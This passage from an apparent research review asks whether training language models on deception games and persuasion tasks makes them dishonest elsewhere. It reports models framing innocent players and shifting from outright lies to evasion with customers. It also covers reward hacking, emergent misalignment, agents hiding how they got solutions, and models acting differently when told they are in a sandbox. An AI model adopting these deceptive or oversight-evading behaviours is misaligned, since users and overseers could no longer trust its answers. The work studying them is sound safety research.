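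In *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026), five players go on three missions, and before each one every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector. Cooperators earn points for helping the mission and for identifying defectors. Defectors earn a large bonus if they sabotage the mission without being caught. The researchers ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models.

They also told ten different stories around the same rules. In one, the players are on a fantasy quest. In another, they work for an insurer, and the defectors deny claims to raise profits. The table shows how often four of the models chose to cooperate:

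| Model | Fantasy | Insurance | Hospital | Policing | All ten stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 95% | 79% | 87% | 78% |
| Gemma3-27B | 85% | 100% | 36% | 12% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 23% | 29% | 22% | 20% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated at least 98% of the time in eight of the stories. The exceptions were the fantasy and a story about criminals that reverses the moral roles. Claude rarely defected, but when it did, it was the most successful defector, winning nearly half of those games. The model best at deceiving was therefore the least inclined to do it, which is a good reason to measure ability and disposition separately.

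Olson and colleagues designed the stories with the "magic circle" in mind, a term from game studies for a space where ordinary social rules do not apply. If models treat games this way, they should defect more often in the fantasy than in the realistic stories. Nine of the 12 models cooperated less in the fantasy than on average, and Qwen2.5 showed by far the largest difference. Gemma3-27B did the opposite, cooperating on the quest and defecting as a police officer. The story affects behaviour, but realism does not always make a model more honest.

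Gemini 2.5 Flash comes closest to showing a stable tendency to defect, since it did so at least 71% of the time in every story. This may be partly because the researchers set the rewards so that a careful defector could expect to outscore a cooperator. But Gemini ranked second from bottom in overall skill, so its frequent defection does not look like good strategy. It may have misunderstood the rules in the same way each time. The rules also openly allowed players to choose the defector's role, so choosing it often is not the same as deceiving people who have asked for honesty.

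*LieCraft* changed the story, while *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) changed the stakes and used eight newer models. Four agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth most to an agent who has the room to itself, and the fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses a point. One agent knows which room to avoid. The researchers told it that this knowledge was secret and told every agent to maximise its score, but did not tell any agent to deceive.

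The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of runs, with rates ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for three other models. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly enough to include saying nothing, and some silent models may only have been keeping the secret. Grok 4.6 mostly stayed silent or went along with a plan that put someone in the death room. Claude Opus 5 suggested the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs, so silence does not explain its deception rate.

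The researchers then told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal. Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 100% to 76%, and every other model stayed within ten points of its earlier rate. Letting all the agents know that one of them had the information reduced deception much more. It almost disappeared in several models, and Claude Opus 5's rate fell to 18%. The other agents now had a reason to ask who knew, and most models answered honestly, though Grok 4.6 often denied knowing.

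In a game, "death" usually means losing a turn or some points. It would be alarming if the models had understood that they were really sending someone to their death and did not care, but Casey and colleagues accept that a model may give less weight to the consequences if it treats the setting as a game. Raising the stakes in a fiction may therefore be a poor substitute for raising them in a task the model has reason to treat as real.

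### The comparison with ape-language research

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. The chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", which looked like a new phrase for an unfamiliar animal. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest sequence of signs, 16 in all, was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange.

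Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute, argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, is repeating these mistakes. They do not dismiss the risk, but they object that many studies rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, never specify what would count as scheming, and describe results in terms of what a model wants or believes.

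The best-known evidence that Cicero deceived people consists of four exchanges that critics picked out of its game records. Duffy and colleagues likewise describe two games played by Kimi K2. In one, playing France, it demanded that Italy withdraw two armies and offered peace in return. Italy complied, but Kimi K2 later invaded. In the other, playing Turkey against OpenAI's o3, it gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire and, when it was nearly eliminated, passed o3 information about Italy. Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi K2 dominates weaker models and submits to stronger ones.

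The two games also differed in the country Kimi K2 played and its position on the board, so the opponent's strength may not have been the cause. The researchers could easily add a control by changing only the opponent, because their software can replay a saved position dozens of times.

Duffy and colleagues describe Kimi K2's play against Italy as "ruthless opportunism", which makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. The diary entry they quote gives only military reasons for the invasion and does not mention the agreement. The model may have decided to betray Italy, or it may have lost track of its promise. Summerfield and colleagues found the same problem in a study of models playing chess against a strong program. The study's definition of hacking included unexpected moves because the model might be trying to confuse the program, but such moves might simply be bad play.

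Summerfield and colleagues also compare a language model to an actor. Someone who plays a gangster convincingly on stage is not necessarily violent at home. This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions from Diplomacy, where the researchers assign the model a country and tell it to conquer Europe. It is weaker against *LieCraft*, where the models chose their own parts. An actor who nearly always chose to play the villain in ten different plays would show at least a preference for such roles.

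A common reply is that rare events can matter even when they do not form a pattern, because a single incident can do damage. In DeepMind's Diplomacy experiments, for example, an agent that kept 99.8% of its peace deals gained an advantage by breaking the few that mattered most. Casey and colleagues point to a more serious case from 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, and that some had tested ways to hide how they obtained their solutions.

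Small studies can easily miss such behaviour. Casey and colleagues ran each model 49 times in each condition. A model that deceived nobody in 49 runs could still have a true rate of about 7%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Researchers would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs. At that rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day would do it about 1,000 times daily.

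Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes can reveal worst cases, but they want to know whether the behaviour recurs. A tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and one call is not enough to tell which. One well-documented case may justify precautions, but a claim about a system's disposition is a prediction about what it will do next time, so it needs evidence that the behaviour recurs.

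### A test for a disposition

To test such a claim, researchers should change the situation and see whether the deception continues. The main explanations predict different results:

| Change | A disposition to deceive | Following the conventions of a game | Incompetence or inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same rules appear as ordinary work | Deception continues | It falls | Broken promises continue |
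| The victim would suffer more | It continues | It may continue if the harm seems fictional | They continue |
| Deceiving brings no advantage | It usually falls | It usually falls | They continue |
| The instructions forbid deception | It continues | It falls | They continue |

A model meets the test for a disposition to deceive if it keeps deceiving when the wording, the harm to the victim and the permission to deceive change, but deceives less when it has nothing to gain. The last condition matters because a model that cannot keep track of its promises would break them in every version, even when it gained nothing. The rate of deception need not stay exactly the same across the other changes, but researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference would count against the claim that the model has this disposition.

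None of these studies runs the whole test on a single model. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept defecting when the story changed, but Qwen2.5 did not. Most of the models in *Four Bridges* kept deceiving when the researchers raised the stakes, though perhaps only because they were playing a game. *LieCraft* offered deception as a role and *Four Bridges* did not forbid it, so neither study tested whether models would deceive without permission. The models had not been trained specifically on these games, so the results cannot show how competitive training would affect them.

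A proper test of the effect of permission would keep the rewards the same and change only what the instructions allow. One version would permit deception, one would not mention it and one would forbid it. The prohibition would have to specify whether it covers silence and evasive answers as well as false statements. Otherwise, a model that withholds information might be following a narrower reading of the rule.

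## Whether training on competitive games changes a language model outside them

He, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on how competitive training affects a language model. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, they rewarded a small model for winning games in which some players must hide who they are, and compared its honesty as an assistant before and after the training.

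### Training on hidden-role games

In a hidden-role game, a small hidden side plays against a majority that does not know who belongs to it. He and colleagues used three of these games for training:

- In Werewolves, two werewolves secretly choose a player to kill each night. By day everyone speaks once and votes to execute someone. The villagers win if they remove both werewolves.
- In Undercover, four players share a secret word and two others have a related one, such as "lawn mower" instead of "vacuum cleaner". Everyone describes their word without naming it, then votes on whom to remove.
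- In Insider, one player secretly knows the word that the others are trying to guess with yes-or-no questions. If somebody guesses it, the players vote on who the insider was.

Three similar games were kept for testing. In Spyfall, a spy has to pass as someone who knows a secret location. In Resistance, two spies sabotage missions. In Chameleon, everyone sees the same 16 words, but one player has to give a plausible clue without knowing which word is secret.

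Players on the hidden side can hardly win these games without misleading the others, so the games reward deception more directly than StarCraft II or Dota 2 do. They also give the majority a reason to share information and catch liars.

The main model was Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate the winners' turns in 292 games won by stronger models. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which it played one seat, frozen copies of the imitation-trained version played its teammates, and a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, played the other side. The reward depended on who won under the rules and included a penalty for replies that the game software could not parse, but no term for honesty or deception.

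The researchers dealt the same roles eight times and compared the results. If Rⱼ is the reward in game j, every turn the model took in that game received the score

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean(R)) / sd(R)

where the mean and the standard deviation cover the eight games. Suppose a win is worth +1, a loss −1, and the model wins six of the eight. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so each turn in a won game scores +0.58 and each turn in a lost game −1.73. Training makes turns with positive scores more likely and turns with negative scores less likely. A false accusation in a won game therefore becomes more likely even if it had nothing to do with the win, but over many games the accusations that help will gain most. As with AlphaStar and Cicero, a penalty kept the model from moving too far from what it had learned by imitation.

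Each training step used 288 games. For the tests, the model controlled a whole team against Gemma-3-27B, in 360 games of the trained kinds and 360 of the held-out kinds:

| Share of games won | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 steps | After 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained games | 33.3% | 56.7% | 81.1% | 85.6% |
| Held-out games | 38.6% | 39.7% | 54.4% | 44.7% |

Imitation made almost no difference to how well the model played the held-out games, while reinforcement learning at first improved its play in both the practised and the held-out games. Between steps 180 and 240, the model kept improving at the games it practised but got worse at the others. Some of its play became incoherent. In one game, while playing the chameleon, it announced that it needed to eat some cheese, then guessed its own clue as the secret word.

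The 54.4% is probably higher than the method usually achieves, because He and colleagues chose the 180-step version for its results on the held-out games. When they repeated the run, the model won only 38.1% of held-out games after 180 steps. Ten more runs, with half as many games per step, averaged 45.8% after 240 steps. All ten beat the imitation-trained model, typically by about six points.

The gains were also mostly in games of the same type. In a ranking across 17 games, the trained 4B model improved at hidden-role games, but its results in games the researchers classed as bluffing games did not change significantly.

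### More false accusations and fewer checkable lies

To see how the model was winning, the researchers had another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, label its speeches. Claude could see every player's role and private information, but not how much training the speaker had received or who won. These are the rates for speeches by the hidden side:

| Kind of deception | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 steps | After 240 steps |
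|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accusing a player it knows is innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| Stating a known falsehood about the game | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| White lie, such as feigned agreement | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% |

Other players can check a claim about an earlier vote or clue, but they usually cannot prove that an accusation is insincere. One Resistance spy said of a loyal player, "Robert's consistent push for himself is very suspicious." If Robert later turned out to be loyal, the spy could still claim an honest mistake. A model rewarded only for winning can learn to favour such accusations because they are less likely to expose it.

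He and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning changed how the hidden side deceived rather than how much. The figures clearly show that the kind of deception changed, but whether the amount stayed the same is less certain. One speech can have several labels, so the rows can't be added up to get the share of speeches that were deceptive. The falsehood row also leaves out Undercover, where hidden players often describe the majority's word as if it were their own, as they did in half of their speeches after 180 steps. With Undercover included, the fall in known falsehoods might be smaller or disappear.

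The labels seem reasonably reliable for false accusations. The researchers read 40 randomly chosen labels and agreed with all 16 that marked a false accusation or a white lie. The sample is small, but labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain a rise from 22% to 40%.

The same training made the model more open when it played for the majority. In Werewolves, a villager called the Seer learns each night whether one chosen player is a werewolf. The share of the Seer's speeches that disclosed such a result rose from 35% after imitation to 63% after 180 steps of reinforcement learning. The majority also learned to vote together against werewolves. Like OpenAI Five, which combined teamwork and aggression in one policy, this model became both more candid as a villager and more willing to frame people as a werewolf.

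Only the majority's improvement carried over to a new opponent. The researchers tested this with Qwen3.8-27B, which the model had never met in training:

| Share of games won | Opponent | After imitation | After 180 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority side | Gemma-3-27B | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority side | Qwen3.8-27B | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden side | Gemma-3-27B | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden side | Qwen3.8-27B | 37.5% | 37.5% |

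The model had apparently learned what would fool Gemma, including repeating what opponents had just said. After imitation, 2% of the hidden side's speeches were near-copies of an opponent's, rising to 45% after 120 steps. In one game of Chameleon, the model's player repeated another player's clue, "wool", and then echoed the others' accusation of a citizen named Laura. Everyone voted against Laura, and the chameleon won. An opponent other than Gemma might have noticed the copying and become suspicious.

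This result concerns ability, but a tendency to deceive can spread to a new setting even when the skill does not. The model may have framed innocent players just as often against Qwen3.8-27B without gaining from it, but the researchers did not report those rates.

### The honesty test outside the games

For the test outside the games, the researchers used a benchmark from *AI-LieDar* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). Its 60 scenarios make it hard for a model to be both useful and truthful. For example, a model selling bags might know about a faulty zipper when a customer asks about defects. Su and colleagues based the scenarios on human motives for lying, and found that models told the truth much more often without the motive. The scenarios have no hidden teams or votes, but they still give the model an incentive to mislead.

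He and colleagues ran 290 of these conversations with each version of the 4B model. GPT-6-Luna played the customer or other person and judged the answers. An answer counted as a partial lie if the model concealed the problem or answered evasively, and as falsification if it stated something false outright.

| Outcome | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 steps | After 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
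| Truthful | 15.5% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 23.9% |
| Partial lie | 22.4% | 27.2% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| Falsification | 62.1% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 30.8% |

Falsification fell from 62% to 47% after imitation and to 31% after 240 steps of reinforcement learning. The last drop was 15.9 points (95% interval 9.3 to 22.5). Over the same period, partial lies rose from 27% to 45%, while the change in truthful answers was not statistically significant.

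The model told the truth in about a quarter of conversations both before and after reinforcement learning. Among the untruthful conversations, the share with partial lies rose from 37% after imitation to 60% after 240 steps of reinforcement learning.

This is an improvement in one way, because a customer who gets a vague answer about the zipper can ask again, while one who hears that the bag has no defects has no reason to. But it also makes the problem harder to detect, because someone checking the model's conversations for false statements would find fewer of them even though about as many customers hadn't learned the truth. Evasive answers can still count as deception under Park and colleagues' definition if they regularly leave customers with a false belief that helps the model make a sale.

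### How much of this is transfer from the games

He and colleagues see the model as preferring to avoid claims that others can refute, both in the games and in the conversations. This is plausible, and the two changes developed together as training continued. But in the games the hidden side made more false accusations, which are bold claims about other players, while in the conversations the model became more evasive. A habit of avoiding checkable claims could produce both changes, but so could two separate effects of the training.

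The model may also have improved after imitation because it picked up the general manner of the models it copied, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B, along with their way of playing. Its replies in the honesty test became about half as long, which gave it fewer chances to make false statements. It also became more likely to volunteer a defect, with openings such as "To be transparent, there is a known issue". Researchers could separate these explanations by training another copy of the model on the same three models' answers to ordinary questions.

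Some of the later shift may have occurred because the model was working less well. After reinforcement learning, it took no action on about 4% of its turns in the honesty test, up from 0.1%. An assistant that doesn't answer a question about a faulty zipper conceals the fault without any strategy. Such failures probably explain only part of the change, because partial lies rose by 18 points, and 12 of those points had appeared by step 180, when the model was still playing the held-out games well.

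The experiment also lacks a comparison that would isolate the effect of practicing deception. One copy of the model could train only on the hidden side and another only on the majority side, for the same number of games. If only the first became more evasive with customers, practice at hiding would be the likely cause. If both did, the cause would more likely be something they shared, such as the reward for winning or the format of the games.

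If the warning set out earlier is right, the model should deceive more outside the games after training. The results don't show an overall increase, but they don't rule one out. The rate of truthful answers was 5.4 points lower after 180 steps than after imitation, and a test with only 290 conversations could easily miss a real drop of that size. The bounded-play reading predicts no change, which fits the rate of truthful answers but not the shift from falsification to evasion. Part of the result fits the deflationary reading, because the model's additional wins against a new opponent came when it played on the majority side, where it had learned to cooperate and find liars.

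This evidence comes from one run of a small model, with 4 billion parameters, on one benchmark. The researchers also trained versions with 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and both got better at the games, but they reported honesty results only for the 4-billion-parameter model. The benchmark changed the setting but did not vary whether the model had permission to deceive, so it covers only part of the test for a disposition.

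Unlike AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, this model mostly learned to beat one fixed opponent, which may be why its tricks did not work on another. The researchers also tried self-play, but after about 90 steps the model began producing text until it hit the length limit, and restarting the run did not help. They reported no honesty results for the self-play version.

### Zero-sum self-play and reasoning

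Other researchers have made self-play work with language models, mainly to improve their reasoning. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three two-player games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation over resources. A single model played both sides, and its reward depended only on the game's result.

Using one model for both sides creates a difficulty, because the first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage. The training should not treat a win from the easier position as a sign of especially good play. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average b of the results for each game and role, and used the difference

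A = R − b

where R is the result of the game. If the first player averages +0.3, a win in that role counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its accuracy at mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

With the correction, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the games contained no such questions. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4%. The researchers think the games taught ways of reasoning that are also useful in mathematics, such as working through the possible cases one by one. This case-by-case reasoning appeared in 72% of the poker games they examined late in training, and in 71% of the mathematics solutions.

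Qwen3-4B-Base had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so part of its gain may have come from learning to give an orderly answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had, gained only 2.0 points. Still, the results show that training on competitive games can change what a model does on unrelated tasks. If training on poker can make a model better at mathematics, it would be unwise to assume that it has no effect on honesty.

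The study did not measure honesty, and its closest test was a game called Truth and Deception, in which one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the untrained model won 49.6% of these games and the model trained on all three games won 84.0%. The win rate measures skill at the game, not whether the model would mislead someone who had asked for the truth.

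It is also doubtful that practice at bluffing caused the improvement. A model trained only on tic-tac-toe, which has no hidden information, won 79.9% of its games of Truth and Deception, and one trained only on Kuhn poker won 81.6%. The untrained model may simply have been bad at following a game, since an ordinary instruction-following version won 75.5% without any of this training.

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) added a cooperative game to this kind of training. They trained versions of Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, a small version of the card game Hanabi, or all three. In Hanabi, the players share one score and must interpret their partner's hints. The researchers then tested the models in systems where several copies answer questions together. The models trained on competitive games did best in a system where the copies debate one another, and the Hanabi model did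 best in one where they cooperate.

This suggests that the kind of game affects how a model later interacts with others, though the differences were small. In the debating system, the tic-tac-toe model averaged 75.0% across the tests and the untrained model 72.5%. The tests measured whether models answered mathematics, science and other factual questions correctly, not whether they were honest with their partners.

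In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 26 new zero-sum games based on the three from *SPIRAL*, and checked that each game worked as described. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base first to imitate a larger model playing these games against itself, then through its own self-play. Its average score on 13 reasoning tests rose from 45.5% to 62.5% after imitation and to 64.9% after self-play.

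Most of that gain came from copying the larger model, and much of it did not depend on games. The researchers also trained the small model to imitate the larger one on the same amount of data from reasoning problems, and it reached 60.8%. Li and colleagues group their 13 tests under mathematics, knowledge, logic, and keeping track of positions and states, and they have no category for honesty.

These experiments would be easy to extend, because Yuan and colleagues already have versions of one model trained separately on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Hanabi. Giving all three the same honesty test would compare the effects of a competitive game without hidden information, one that rewards bluffing, and a cooperative game. If only the poker version became less truthful, the likely cause would be practice at bluffing. If the tic-tac-toe version also did, competition itself would be a better explanation.

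### Training to win customers, votes and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) measured false claims after competitive training on persuasion tasks rather than games. To win over a simulated audience, the models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both instructed to stay truthful, each wrote two messages for every product, candidate or article. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different backgrounds, who read both messages and chose one. The researchers trained each model on the message that most of them preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what each person had thought of the two messages.

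After training, the researchers gave the models 1,024 new products, candidates or articles and had GPT-4o check the messages against the original descriptions. The table shows the share of messages with false or misleading claims:

| Task and model | Before training | Trained on preferred messages | Also trained on the audience's thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
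| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The most striking figure in the paper's summary is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The increase is real, but the checker still found no false claim in more than 95% of the posts.

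Some of the false claims were small additions. One trained model wrote that a watch case was silicone, although the product description did not give the material. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article gave the toll as at least 78. The simulated audience was given only the two messages, so it could not penalise invented details. El and Zou note that real users may know more and punish fabrications, which could reduce the effect.

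The link between winning and false claims was also inconsistent. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained fewer false claims. In sales, Qwen made more false claims, although its pitches became barely more persuasive. When the researchers described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of personal biographies, false claims on average still rose in sales but did not change in elections.

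Even where the increase is clear, it occurred within the trained task. A model trained to write sales pitches wrote more misleading pitches for new products. It had therefore not just memorised particular pitches, but the job, the kind of audience and the measure of success were all the same. Evidence of transfer would be more false claims in a task the model had not trained on, such as answering a medical question. The paper's subtitle uses the term "emergent misalignment", which usually refers to broad bad behaviour after training on a narrow bad task, but the models were not tested for bad behaviour outside the three trained tasks.

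Training can do harm even if it changes a model's behaviour only within the task. A company that trains a model to sell will probably use it to sell, and the training may make its pitches less honest. Here the study supports the part of Park and colleagues' argument about deception nobody asked for. It does not show whether a model that learned to win at poker or Werewolves would mislead a customer.

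El and Zou could test for transfer with their existing models by giving the election task to the models trained on sales, and vice versa. If training on one task made a model produce more false claims in the other, the model would have learned something more general than how to please one kind of audience.

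## Whether permission to deceive keeps the behaviour inside the game

The bounded-play reading assumes that a learner can tell permitted deception, such as a bluff in poker, from forbidden deception, such as a seller inventing a product feature. Practice at the permitted kind then wouldn't make the learner less honest elsewhere. The best evidence on this comes from experiments in which researchers trained language models on bad behaviour, sometimes with a reason that made it acceptable, and then asked them about other things. None of these experiments used strategy games, so they bear on the question only by analogy.

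### How bad behaviour spreads from a narrow task

In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained language models on coding requests in which every answer contained a security flaw that the assistant did not mention. The models went on to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that these answers included praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to open questions such as how to make a quick buck. The rate rose to 65% when the researchers worded the questions to resemble coding tasks.

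Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same flawed code, but with requests in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. These models did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. Betley and colleagues suggested that a well-meaning assistant has a good reason to write flawed code for a class, so the examples no longer imply that the assistant is malicious.

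This result supports the bounded-play reading, because the assistant's answers were identical and only the reason for them changed. A model can apparently learn to do something harmful on request without becoming harmful in general.

### How few bad examples it takes

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested whether dishonesty spreads in the same way. They trained small open models on insecure code, wrong mathematics or bad medical advice, then evaluated them on MASK, a benchmark that separates lying from ignorance. MASK first uses a neutral question to establish what the model believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else, for example by having it sell a product under investigation for harmful substances. An answer given under pressure is dishonest if it contradicts the model's answer to the neutral question.

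On the part of MASK about providing facts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 56.9 for honesty after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics. It scored 55.1 after training on correct medical advice and 38.0 after training on wrong medical advice. Most of the results showed a similar drop in honesty, though wrong mathematics did not lower it on every part of the benchmark.

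The researchers then mixed bad medical answers into a set of ordinary instructions and answers. They compared each resulting model with the original model and with a control trained only on the ordinary data. When bad answers made up just 1% of the data, the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was, in relative terms, 25% lower than the original model's and more than 30% lower than the control's. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same proportion of bad answers lowered the score by only about 8%.

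A second benchmark, DeceptionBench, gives a weaker result. It checks whether a model's written reasoning agrees with its belief while its final answer contradicts that belief.

| Training data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Deception rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.7% |
| Ordinary data only | 18.9% |
| With 2% bad answers | 22.8% |
| With 20% bad answers | 26.3% |

With 2% bad answers, the model was about one point more deceptive than the original. The increase looks larger against the control because training on ordinary data had reduced deception. The percentages are also consistent with a test of about 180 questions, in which case the model and the control would differ by about seven answers. Llama's deception rate rose clearly above the control's only at 30% bad data, and at 50% it was nearly back to the control's level. The 1% figure therefore comes from one model on one benchmark,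 and other models may have very different thresholds.

Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to training on a reward. They had a model act as a therapist for simulated users, who rated its replies, and then trained it on the highest-rated conversations. Some users were biased, meaning they preferred bad advice. The trained model's deception rate on DeceptionBench was 27.9% with no biased users, 30.5% when a tenth were biased, 28.8% when a fifth were, and 36.5% when all were. Small shares of biased users had no consistent effect, but the model became more deceptive on other questions when all its ratings came from biased users.

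Hu and colleagues did not test a version with permission, so their results can't show whether it would have helped. The results do suggest why a few cases that the permission doesn't cover could matter. For example, the rules of Diplomacy let a player mislead opponents, but that permission would not cover a few training games that also rewarded lying to the people who run the experiment.

### Training with permission

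Researchers have turned the idea behind Betley and colleagues' control into a technique called inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour before each training example, then remove it when they use the model. In a simple test, they trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training examples began with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but went on answering in English.

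Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising. This kind of training tries to reduce

L = −log p(answer | prompt)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the example answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a model asked for code would write a flawed version once in 1,000 times, but half the time if told that a class needs one. Counting only the choice between flawed and sound code, L is about 6.9 without the explanation and 0.7 with it. In the second case the model already does much of what the training asks, so there is less pressure to change how it behaves in general.

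The instruction has to describe the behaviour. Telling the model that it was a "malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, but a similar instruction that said only that it wrote code for users did not. Tan and colleagues also found some emergent misalignment after training models to express unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training examples can therefore have bad side effects even when they harm nobody. Even if a bluff is harmless in poker, learning to bluff could still affect behaviour elsewhere.

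Dubiński and colleagues provide one of the clearest comparisons. They trained GPT-4.1 on bad security advice, with or without a request that explained the advice was for a workshop or similar purpose. Either GPT-4.1 itself or another model, Qwen3-32B, had written the advice. The researchers then asked open questions on other subjects, both plainly and with a note that the answer was for a security class:

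| Request in training | Author of the advice | Misaligned answers, plain question | Misaligned answers, class framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason given | Qwen3-32B | 56.3% | 67.8% |
| No reason given | GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 65.9% |
| Legitimate reason | Qwen3-32B | 0% | 11.6% |
| Legitimate reason | GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% |

With a legitimate reason, the model no longer gave any misaligned answers to plain questions. When it had also trained on its own answers, it stayed well-behaved under the class framing too.

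Anthropic tested the effect of permission in reinforcement learning, which is closer to how game-playing systems learn. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that had learned to earn reward by exploiting flaws in a task. According to Dubiński and colleagues, telling the models during training that such exploits were acceptable reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude.

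Permission can stop bad behaviour from spreading widely without removing the specific behaviour the model learned in training. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, models trained on insecure code with the "evil assistant" instruction still wrote insecure code after the researchers removed the instruction. Tan and colleagues think this may be because the instruction described general malice and did not mention flawed code. A model trained to bluff with a similar instruction might remain harmless in most conversations but still mislead people in a price negotiation, where bluffing is also useful.

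### When the permission becomes a trigger

One group of models in the table above looked safe until the question resembled their training. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, and they found it in models trained on Betley and colleagues' classroom examples. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question came with a note about preparing class materials. The note even said the answer would contain no intentional errors. GPT-4o hardly changed, at 0.3%.

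The experiment closest to a game used trivia questions. The researchers told models to give wrong answers to trivia "as if playing a game", and to answer every other kind of question accurately and helpfully. They then trained the models on 6,000 confident wrong answers under that instruction. Finally, they kept the instruction in place and asked the open questions from the earlier experiments, which were not trivia. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

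| Model | Trained on another model's wrong answers | Trained on its own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

Before this training, the same instruction had produced almost no misaligned answers. The instruction stated exactly where the game ended, but three of the four trained models often went past that limit. Some of these answers may have come from a habit of answering wrongly that had spread a little too far, rather than from general malice, though the difference would matter little to someone asking for advice.

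Training each model on its own answers nearly solved the problem for DeepSeek-V3.1 but made almost no difference for Qwen3-32B. Including reasoning in the training data had a similarly uneven effect. After training on another model's wrong answers and the reasoning behind them, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time under the game instruction, compared with 17.0% for Qwen3-32B.

Other wording can also set off the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models almost never said they were Hitler without the instruction but did so nearly every time with it, compared with 31% for models trained without any instruction. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in a substantial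 share of answers. The results varied widely between training runs, and a different instruction produced a much narrower set of triggers.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models trained on bad behaviour under instructions that said they were in a quarantined environment. On questions unlike the training data, misalignment rose from 0.17 by default to 0.27 when the instructions mentioned a sandbox and 0.33 when they mentioned a simulation. Developers often test models in sandboxes and simulations, so a model could behave worse in a test than in ordinary use. It could also behave better in a test that lacks the cues found in a real task.

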